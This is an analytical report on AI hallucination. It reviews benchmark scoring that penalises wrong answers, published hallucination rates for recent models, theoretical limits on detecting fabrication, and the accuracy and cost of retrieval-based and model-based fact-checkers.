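The expected score is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, guessing improves the expected score only above 75% confidence. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the model should answer. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

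No single penalty for errors suits every use, because a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to add "open rubrics" to existing tests, so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

### The SimpleQA experiment

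The main experiment tested whether open rubrics would reward developers for reducing fabrication. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues queried four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered every SimpleQA question with and without the consistency check described earlier, in which it answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives the average score per question. "Hidden" means the question didn't mention the scoring, and "stated" means it did.

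| Model | Hidden, no penalty | Hidden, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
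| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. A developer who chose by accuracy would reject the check, even though it removes many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the check improves every score.

When the scoring is stated, the check helps even if errors carry no penalty, but the gains are only 0.01 or 0.02. They also come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

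I think the more interesting comparison for a funder is between stating the penalty and running the check.

Telling Grok 4 about the penalty raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22, slightly higher than with the check alone. The two helped Claude Opus 4.5 equally, and the check helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro more. An extra instruction takes almost no compute, whereas the check needs a second answer and a comparison. This is good evidence for this kind of prevention, though every model scored highest with both.

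Stating the penalty for errors was not enough when the penalty was high. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too little.

The experiment also didn't test the most important step, which is whether a model trained on the new scores would fabricate less in ordinary use. It showed only that different scoring would favour a method that reduces fabrication. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model might learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't.

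### How far models now differ

Models already differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, maintains the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

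The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part or declined. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

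The next table converts these rates into shares of all questions. Some entries are estimated from the published accuracy, rates and net scores. GPT-6.2 Astra has a range because its accuracy ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, which means GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was between 65% and 79%.

| Model and effort setting | Right, % of questions | Wrong, % of questions | Hallucination rate | Right, % of right and wrong answers |
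|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | 12 | about 57% | 87 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 65–79 | 12–21 | 59% | 76–86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65 | 17 | 50% | 79 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 11% | 93 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 4% | 96 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong because it has more knowledge. A model can also have a low rate without much knowledge. One that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%.

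The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, complicates the comparison. The Claude and GPT models ran at "max" and the Gemini models at "high", and companies define these labels differently. The setting can matter a lot, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium.

Which model is best depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 67 points to 46. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would give Fable about −30 and Argon about 30, though Fable might abstain more often if it were told about the heavier penalty. Someone looking for ideas would probably prefer Fable, while someone who can't check the answers might be better off with Argon.

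Rates can also change quickly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in late 2025. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* puts the next version 38 points lower, at about 50%. Argon reached 4% in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. The older figures come from an earlier set of questions, so the exact differences aren't reliable, but the change in questions alone is unlikely to explain drops this large.

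These drops are the strongest evidence that prevention works, at least for short factual questions, but progress isn't steady. On the current questions, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon, although Carbon also answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly. The published rates don't show how Google achieved its low figures, since a hidden check on the model's drafts would produce the same results as better training.

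Some tests have begun to change as Kalai and colleagues recommend. AA-Omniscience counts towards a widely followed overall ranking, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise in the ranking to fewer hallucinations. A legal test on the same site now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Developers therefore have more reason to prevent fabrication than in mid-2025, though nobody has shown that the new scoring caused the improvement.

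Quiz questions are also a poor guide to how often models fabricate in ordinary use. Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases that users flagged. These cases are closer to everyday use than quiz questions are, but like the court database, they leave out fabrications that nobody noticed.

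### The analogy with factories

The June 2026 essay that rejects detection as a strategy argues by analogy with manufacturing. Postwar Japanese factories, it says, threw away 90% of the vacuum tubes they made and regarded this as quality control. Decades later, Japanese makers of memory chips improved their production process until 70% or 80% of their chips worked, compared with 50% or 60% at Intel, and drove Intel out of the business. The essayist concludes that manufacturers have to build quality in, because inspection at the end of the line is late, expensive and incomplete. On this view, hallucination detection is a form of end-of-line inspection, and the money should go into models that recognise the limits of their knowledge. The essayist discloses having co-founded a company that follows this approach, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

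The analogy with chip making holds for the amount of ongoing work. A detector has to check every answer for as long as people use the model, whereas a better model needs no extra work from its users. The analogy also illustrates the argument about incentives, because a chip maker loses money on every faulty chip and so has a reason to fix the process, but a developer may gain leaderboard points when its model guesses.

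However, factories that work to prevent defects still inspect their products. The Japanese manufacturers in the essay won by improving production, but they kept testing. If 80% of a company's chips work, it has to find the other 20% before shipping. Without testing, it also wouldn't know that figure, and its engineers couldn't tell whether a change to the process had helped.

A factory also makes the same product repeatedly, to a specification its engineers know, whereas people keep asking a chatbot new questions. Some are about facts it has no way to find, such as the birthday of a private person who never published it. No improvement in the process can supply that date. The best possible output is "I don't know", and to produce it at the right moment, the model has to detect that it is about to guess. The models in the SimpleQA experiment were bad at this even when the prompt stated the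 penalty for an error.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can agree that current models fabricate, that some questions will always be unanswerable, and that a wrong answer is often worse than none. They disagree on these points:

1. **Whether a detector must already know the answer.** The essayist argues that it must, in which case the detector could replace the model. Supporters of detection reply that looking up whether a court case exists is much easier than writing a good brief.
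2. **How much detectors catch.** If all the methods miss the same stable errors, combining them won't help much.
3. **Whether people can do the checking themselves.** If careful readers find most fabrications, automatic detectors matter less. The invented references that survived peer review suggest that they often don't.
4. **Whether published detection scores can be trusted.** A detector may do well on the questions that its developers chose and badly on anything else.
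5. **Whether detectors remain useful as models improve.** Precision falls as fabrications become rarer, and those that remain may be harder to find.
6. **How many right answers are worth losing to avoid a wrong one.** Prevention through abstention makes a model less useful to people who would rather have a guess, and so does a detector that withholds sound answers.
7. **Whether the two compete at all.** The consistency check, for example, serves both purposes. If much of the research does too, a funder may not have to choose.

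## Whether a detector must already know the right answer

The June 2026 essay that compares detectors to factory inspectors also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the comparison. A model invents an answer because it lacks the knowledge to give the right one, and a detector needs that same knowledge to recognise the answer as false. Anyone who had a system with that knowledge could use it to answer the question and wouldn't need the detector. The essayist adds that the wording doesn't reveal the error, because a model writes an invented drug dose as fluently as a real one. The errors an imperfect detector misses will also tend to be the most plausible ones, which are the most likely to fool people. The essayist accepts detectors as a backstop, but not as the main plan.

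For a perfect detector, the argument that it must already know the right answer is close to a proof. If it could always tell whether a proposed birthday was right, one could find the birthday by trying all 365 dates and keeping the one it accepted. An imperfect detector can work with much less information. Somebody who knows only that a person was born in July can reject 334 of the 364 wrong dates, or 92%, without rejecting the right one, but has only a 1 in 31 chance of guessing the birthday.

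Knowing the month does not help a detector, however, if the model also used the month and gave the wrong day in July. So the objection is partly right, because a detector needs some information that the model did not use when it wrote the answer.

### Recognising an answer without being able to give it

Sometimes the model itself holds that information. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Throughout training, they tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could judge a proposed answer. The models learned to judge answers before they could state the facts themselves. Kalai and colleagues' theorem links poor judgement to errors in generated text, but a model that judges answers well evidently may still fail to recall them.

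The same gap appears in a much larger model. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judges a right score and a wrong score for the same game independently, it will accept only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

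The wrong scores came from the researchers, though, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to reject. This check also misses some kinds of error. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with an updated version in training, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. And if the training data mention a fact too rarely, a model can neither state nor recognise it.

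*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives the objection more support. It found that a judge model, a language model that grades answers, struggles on questions it cannot answer itself, even if it agrees well with human graders overall. Recognizing a correct answer may be easier than recalling it on average, but a judge working from memory is least reliable on the answers most likely to need checking.

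### Looking something up

One reader replied to the essay that Scrabble players settle challenges with a dictionary, so nobody at the table has to know the word. Similarly, a program can check whether a court case exists without knowing any law. Krumdick and colleagues found that good reference answers can make up for a judge model's own lack of knowledge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with human graders when it was given good human-written answers than the stronger GPT-4o did with machine-written ones. This still required people who knew the answers, though the judge didn't have to.

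Whether a system could "serve the truth" directly depends on the task. A search that exposes a wrong expansion of PGGB may also turn up the right one, so it would have been better to search before answering. For a legal brief, a database can confirm that a case exists, but it can't write the argument, and the checker has nothing to search for until the model has named a case.

Looking up a reference is less conclusive than looking up a Scrabble word. A word missing from the Scrabble dictionary is invalid by definition, but no index determines which scientific papers exist. Some real references fail a search, as Zhao and colleagues' baseline showed, and some invented ones now appear in Google Scholar. The objection doesn't apply to lookup when a reliable and nearly complete record covers the claim. For a private person's birthday, the checker can report only that it found no support. That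 is enough to flag the claim under the definition used here, but some flagged claims will be true.

### Noticing a contradiction

When a chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, at least two had to be wrong, because a dissertation has only one title. A detector can conclude this without knowing anything about the dissertation. It still wouldn't know the real title, so it couldn't supply the correct answer instead. For errors that vary from one response to the next, this is the clearest counterexample to the objection that a detector must already know the right answer.

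Farquhar and colleagues' method, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, does poorly on errors that a model repeats consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and separated the errors that recurred every time (stable errors) from the rest (unstable errors). They then tested the method on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on unstable errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on stable ones, where it did worse than guessing in most tests.

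A second model can supply some of the missing disagreement. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. The second model may not need to know more than the first. A probe on the hidden states of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model detected its stable errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.825, and adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845. The gain is small, but it would be hard to explain if a detector had to know more than the model it checks.

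Different models share some mistakes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered more than 90% of questions about stock market prices correctly, but Davidson and colleagues found that they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. If every available model makes the same error, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

### Reading signs of ignorance

A detector can also look for evidence that the model was guessing, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows where this works. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. A detector that looks for guessing can catch the first error but may miss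 the second, which comes from a real but misleading association.

Cheang and colleagues separated two kinds of error in Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model, guesses and misleading associations, by blocking the flow of information from the person's name and measuring how much the prediction changed. Probes distinguished guesses from right answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. The AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.69 for errors based on misleading associations, because the model produces them in much the same way as it recalls a fact.

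Guesses made up 84% of Llama's errors in this experiment, so for most errors, a detector that looks for signs of ignorance doesn't need to know the right answer. Misleading associations caused the other 16%, but they caused about 1% of the errors on the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 29% on those with the most. People probably ask about famous subjects more often, so misleading associations may cause well over 16% of errors in everyday use.

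Popular myths can even reverse a detector's signal. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested a detector that treats variation in a model's internal activity as a sign of fabrication. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC was below 0.5, worse than chance, because the model repeated myths with little variation. Reversing the score raises the AUROC to 0.73, but a user would have to know beforehand that a question involved a myth. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) proves that when simplified models are trained on data with a strong misleading correlation, no fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 detects the resulting errors.

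The essayist's alternative is a system that recognises the limits of its own knowledge, but training a model to do this has also worked poorly on the errors that are hardest for these detectors, those caused by misleading associations. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had guessed, and it then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, along with 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it instead to decline questions it had got wrong because of misleading associations, it declined only 33% of new ones.

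### Learning from true statements alone

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) gives part of the objection a mathematical form. It starts from language identification, a problem that E. Mark Gold studied in 1967. Here a "language" is the set of all statements that would be true in one possible world, and the candidate languages form a numbered list L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. An adversary secretly picks one language, K, as the truth and reads out its statements one at a time. The order is arbitrary and statements may repeat, but each must eventually appear. After every statement, a learner guesses which language is K. The learner identifies K "in the limit" if its guesses are right from some point on, even if it never knows that it has reached that point.

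Hallucination detection adds a language model, which the theory treats as the set G of everything the model can output. The detector can check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any particular listed set, but it is not told which listed set is K. After each true example, it must output a verdict on whether G contains anything outside K. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

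Suppose the statements are whole numbers. Either all of them are true, or only those up to some unknown limit are. The model outputs every whole number, so it fabricates if and only if there is a limit. A detector given 1 to 7 as examples of true statements can't tell whether 8 is a fabrication, because those examples fit a limit of 7, a limit of 20 and no limit.

More examples don't help. The adversary can repeat 1 until the detector reports that the model fabricates, which it must eventually do because 1 might be the limit. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector reports fabrication again, moves on to 3, and continues forever. The list includes every whole number, so it is valid for the world without a limit, where the model never fabricates. But the detector reports fabrication infinitely often, so it never settles on the correct verdict.

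Karbasi and colleagues generalise this in their first theorem, which states that a detector exists for a collection of sets if and only if a learner can identify every set in the collection in the limit. Building a detector from such a learner is straightforward. Once the learner has settled on K, the detector checks all possible statements in order for one that the model outputs and that is not in K. If there is such a statement, the detector reaches it after finitely many steps.

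In the other direction, a working detector can be used to build a learner. Suppose K is the numbers up to 7. The learner can discard a limit of 5 as soon as it receives 6 as an example, but no true example will ever rule out a limit of 20, because the numbers up to 20 include all of K. The learner therefore runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output. The detector must eventually flag the numbers up to 20, since they include 8, which is not in K. From some point on, K is the first candidate in the list that contains every example so far and is not flagged by the detector.

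Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which collections a learner can identify. Each set must have a finite sample of its statements that no smaller set in the collection fully contains. The set of all whole numbers has no such sample here, because any finite sample fits under some limit. Few collections meet this condition, so Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from true examples alone is impossible for most collections. However, their own illustration is mistaken. In a collection made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the smallest number heard so far eventually identifies the set, but they state that no detector exists for this collection.

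### Adding labelled falsehoods

In the second theorem, the adversary reads out every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. Detection then becomes possible for every countable collection, meaning any collection that one can number as a list. In the example, hearing that 8 is false rules out the unlimited set and every limit above 7. The detector can say that the model doesn't fabricate until it hears a labelled falsehood that the model outputs, and then change its verdict for good. (The procedure printed in the proof would also accuse a model of fabricating if it merely left out a true statement, but this simpler rule avoids the problem.)

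Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training with human feedback. It also supports part of the essayist's objection, because a detector given only true statements usually lacks information it needs. But the second theorem is a weaker reply to the rest of the objection than it seems, because the labelled list is an answer key that eventually covers everything, and the detector flags the model only after the list has marked one of the model's fabrications as false. In the example, one falsehood also settles the status of 9, 10 and every later number, but that is because the numbers are ordered. Acronyms have no such order, so learning that PGGB doesn't stand for "Perfect Guard Group Buy" doesn't help the detector judge the next one.

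The verdict also applies to the whole model, whereas a reader needs to know whether a particular answer is sound. A single false output is enough to make "it fabricates" the right verdict, and we already know that current chatbots sometimes fabricate. The theorems give no error rate for judging individual answers and no number of examples after which a detector becomes reliable. They also don't rule out any particular product, since a detector that searches the web has a source besides its examples. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs, whether it can tolerate wrong labels, and whether detecting only fabrication rates above some threshold would be easier.

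An experiment by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) gives a rough idea of how much labelled errors help. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, they used the hidden states of three small models to choose answers to multiple-choice science questions. A scoring rule derived by comparing right answers with blank ones chose correctly 26% to 35% of the time. Comparing right answers with wrong ones raised this to between 45% and 67%. Doubling the number of labelled questions from 50 to 100 brought no improvement. Judging one answer by itself is harder than picking the best of several, and the method's AUROC on that harder task was only 0.69.

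## Checking claims against documents and search results

Documents are the most direct source of information that the model did not use. A checker that relies on them takes a finished text, searches Wikipedia, the web or a supplied file for evidence about each statement, and flags whatever the evidence doesn't support. Its results depend heavily on whether it can find the right document. This is much less of a problem when the task is to compare a summary with its source or to look up whether a citation exists.

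### From a biography to a score

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921." A typical checker works in five steps:

1. Split the text into claims. A language model usually does this, and here it should find four.
2. Restore missing context, so that "she" becomes "Marie Curie". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it means.
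3. Find evidence. The software turns each claim into a search query and keeps the passages that match best.
4. Test entailment. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" entails that she was born in Warsaw, but not that she grew up there.
5. Combine the verdicts.

With an encyclopedia entry as evidence, the result is:

| Claim | Encyclopedia entry | Verdict |
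|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891 | Left for Paris in 1891 | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Shared it in 1903 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921 | Won it in 1911 | Unsupported |

The score is the fraction of claims that are supported, here 3/4 = 0.75. It depends partly on how finely the software splits the text. If the software separated the chemistry prize from its date, there would be five claims, four of them supported, and the same text would score 0.80.

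An average is useful for comparing chatbots, but a reader needs to know which claim is wrong. Checking many claims also produces more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 79% of error-free biographies that contain 30 claims (1 − 0.95³⁰).

### Why unsupported does not mean false

The encyclopedia contradicts the date 1921. Suppose instead that the fourth claim had been that Curie and her husband toured France by bicycle after their wedding. This is true, but a short entry may not mention it, in which case the score would again be 0.75.

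Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this score in *FActScore*. It measures whether a chosen source supports the claims, not whether they are true. They examined 30 claims by the search-based chatbot Perplexity that human annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. For 13 of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. Annotators marked another seven as unsupported because a page didn't mention something it probably would have mentioned if it were true, such as an actress's role in a famous film. Three were annotators' mistakes, typically because the subject's own page left out a minor fact. Most of the rest were subjective statements.

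A claim's absence from a source is therefore good evidence against the claim only if we would expect the source to cover it. For this reason, some checkers have three verdicts: supported, refuted, and not enough information. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the stricter definition adopted earlier, which counts anything unverifiable as a hallucination. They concede that this includes some harmless content, such as an idea for a research paper.

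### FActScore, SAFE and MiniCheck

Min and colleagues asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They split the text into claims because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of Perplexity's. The share for ChatGPT fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

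Those chatbots are long outdated. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2025 with their own automatic checker, and the model scored 94.5% on biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% on those of about 500. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the newer checker also accepts evidence from outside Wikipedia.

Human checking cost Min and colleagues $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version. In 2024 Wei and colleagues published SAFE, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and runs five searches per claim by default.

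To compare these methods with human raters, Zhao, Liu and colleagues had three people with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies, and treated the majority verdict as correct. Their own method, BAFE, first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page, then runs one Google search if the page doesn't support the claim.

| Method | Agreement with human raters | Cost per response | Time per response |
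|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checked claims against a single page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it marked the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported, because only the film's page mentions the director. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and irrelevant results sometimes led to wrong verdicts.

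*MiniCheck* (2024) reduced the computation needed for the entailment test. A biography in the FActScore data has 26 to 41 claims, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 tests. MiniCheck's largest version has only 770 million parameters. To train it, its developers had GPT-4 write documents supporting a claim, in which each fact in the claim follows only from two sentences together. GPT-4 then wrote versions that left out one of the two sentences, and these usually no longer support the claim. This taught the small model to combine sentences instead of matching words.

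On ten collections of human-labelled claims, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it flags, so guessing scores 50%. Checking all of the roughly 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Splitting sentences into claims barely helped GPT-4, raising its score by 0.3 points while doubling the cost, and it lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points. Restoring context didn't help either. However, the test supplied the evidence, and both steps may still help when a system has to find the evidence itself.

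### Judge models as checkers

Many checkers use a judge model to test entailment. Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis (2026), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, found judge models in 17 of 50 studies, more than any other technique. Only six of the 17 gave the judge outside evidence. The others relied on language models' existing knowledge or on the consistency of their answers.

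The prompt can be simple. The automatic version of FActScore gives the judge some retrieved passages, the claim, and then the words "True or False?" If token probabilities are available, the software compares those of "True" and "False". Otherwise it uses the judge's written answer.

The passages matter a great deal. The next table shows what share of claims ChatGPT, acting as the judge, marked as supported in the biographies by each chatbot:

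| Verdicts from | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Judge without passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Judge with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Random verdicts | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, its estimates for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were worse than those from random verdicts. ChatGPT is an old model, but its errors fit the later finding by Krumdick and colleagues that judges do poorly on questions they can't answer themselves. Even when ChatGPT was given passages, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

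Min and colleagues also found that the most accurate judge of individual claims did not always give the most accurate overall score. A small Llama model, combined with a second statistical test, estimated ChatGPT's score as 58.7%, which was almost exactly right. It was worse than the ChatGPT judge on individual claims, but its errors in accepting false claims and rejecting true ones cancelled out. Users of a detector care whether a particular flag is right, and an accurate average over thousands of claims is weak evidence of that.

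Human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compared the verdicts of a small model, gpt-5-nano, with those of two graduate students on 200 claims from the FActScore data. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. This suggests that the model judges claims about as well as one graduate student. It doesn't show that the model is right 77% of the time, because at least one student was wrong whenever the two disagreed.

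Bestetti and colleagues warn of "recursive hallucinations", in which a model acting as judge fabricates something while assessing another model's fabrication. Researchers try to limit this by giving the judge evidence or taking a majority vote among several judges, though the judges can make the same mistakes.

### What newer checkers achieve

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the more demanding recent tests. It matches human verdicts to 5,020 sentences from 380 chatbot responses and adds two sets of scientific answers. The paper's own checker judges simple sentences whole, because splitting them can produce meaningless fragments or change what a claim means. For a complicated sentence, it checks each link between two entities separately and runs a second search for the parts it could not settle.

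The second search made a large difference. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and with this extra step open to every sentence, the results on the chatbot responses were:

| Evidence | Supported sentences passed | Unsupported sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten search results | 94.5% | 16.1% |
| Twenty search results | 97.0% | 10.9% |
| Passages from five full web pages | 93.3% | 8.9% |
| Ten results, then a second search where needed | 88.9% | 52.0% |

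Giving the judge more text at once made it miss more errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material interfered. The first checker in the table was right about 79% of sentences. Based on the same figures, about 80% of the sentences were supported, so marking every sentence as supported would have been slightly more accurate.

With a stronger judge, GPT-5.1, and a second search only for complicated sentences, the checker flagged 80% of unsupported sentences but also 33% of supported ones. An editor might accept that many false alarms when checking an important document, but few other people would.

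Averaged over the three collections, the best version had a balanced accuracy of 70.4%, using the open model Qwen3-235B. SAFE scored 53.5% with GPT-4o-mini, although it had agreed with human raters on 84.5% of biography claims. The different measures probably explain part of the gap between SAFE's two figures, because when most claims are true, a lenient checker can agree with people often and still miss most of the errors. The methods also searched in different ways, and Wang and colleagues have an interest in their own method doing well. On the sentences that both ElementCheck and an older checker, VeriScore, covered, the two were about equally good at separating supported from unsupported sentences. ElementCheck was better only when the task also required distinguishing false sentences from unverifiable ones.

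None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But the results suggest that choosing what to search for matters at least as much as the amount of evidence. *SAGE* (2025), which checks short answers, likewise reports that repeated searches with revised queries cost more than a single search but are more reliable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

Agents that search take this further. At each step, the agent in *ToE* (2026) chooses among eight actions: searching the general web, Wikipedia, arXiv, social media, Reddit or fact-checking sites such as Snopes; looking for counter-evidence; or stopping. It takes at most five steps per claim and learns by reinforcement learning, trying many sequences of actions and repeating those that earn a reward. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) trains an agent in a similar way and finds that feedback on the intermediate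 stages, as well as the final verdict, is critical. Searching for counter-evidence seems especially worthwhile, since a query that repeats a false claim tends to find pages that repeat it too.

*VeriFastScore* (2025) trained a model for speed, and it checks responses 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the model had a balanced accuracy of 58.4%, at the low end of VeriScore's range of 58% to 65% with different judges.

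Another approach is to train a detector on examples of fabrication. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert errors of 11 kinds into correct answers and trained open models on about 90,000 examples. The detectors identify the kind of error, mark the wrong words and write a correction. In one example, a chatbot lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as pretrained language models. The detector marks TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, and replaces it with RoBERTa.

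The largest HAD model, with 14 billion parameters, correctly classified 89.1% of the answers in its developers' own test, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o. The test favoured HAD because the same procedure had produced the errors in both the training data and the test. The model still often failed to flag plain factual mistakes.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are. HAD's F1 was 0.36 for facts a chatbot recalled wrongly and 0.27 for facts it confused or misinterpreted. Giving HAD a passage from Wikipedia raised these to 0.38 and 0.52, and raised its F1 for invented people, things and concepts from 0.81 to 0.98. A trained detector evidently still needs evidence to check claims against, especially if it is a small model that stores few facts. HAD also assumes that each output contains at most one false passage, which is unrealistic for a long report.

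### When the source is supplied

Summaries are easier to check because the checker already has the document. So are answers from retrieval systems, which fetch documents and use them to answer questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple Jobs's mentor returned to in Japan. The model answered Eihei-ji, which does not appear in the paragraphs. A checker needs only those paragraphs to flag the answer as unfaithful.

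The checker still has to read carefully. *MiniCheck* describes a summary of a radio interview about flight delays. According to the summary, some airlines blame weather and labour problems they can't control, and experts disagree. In the interview, the expert rejects the labour excuse but accepts the weather excuse in a brief concession in the middle of the reply. Three of the summary's four claims are sound, and the fourth is wrong only because of that concession.

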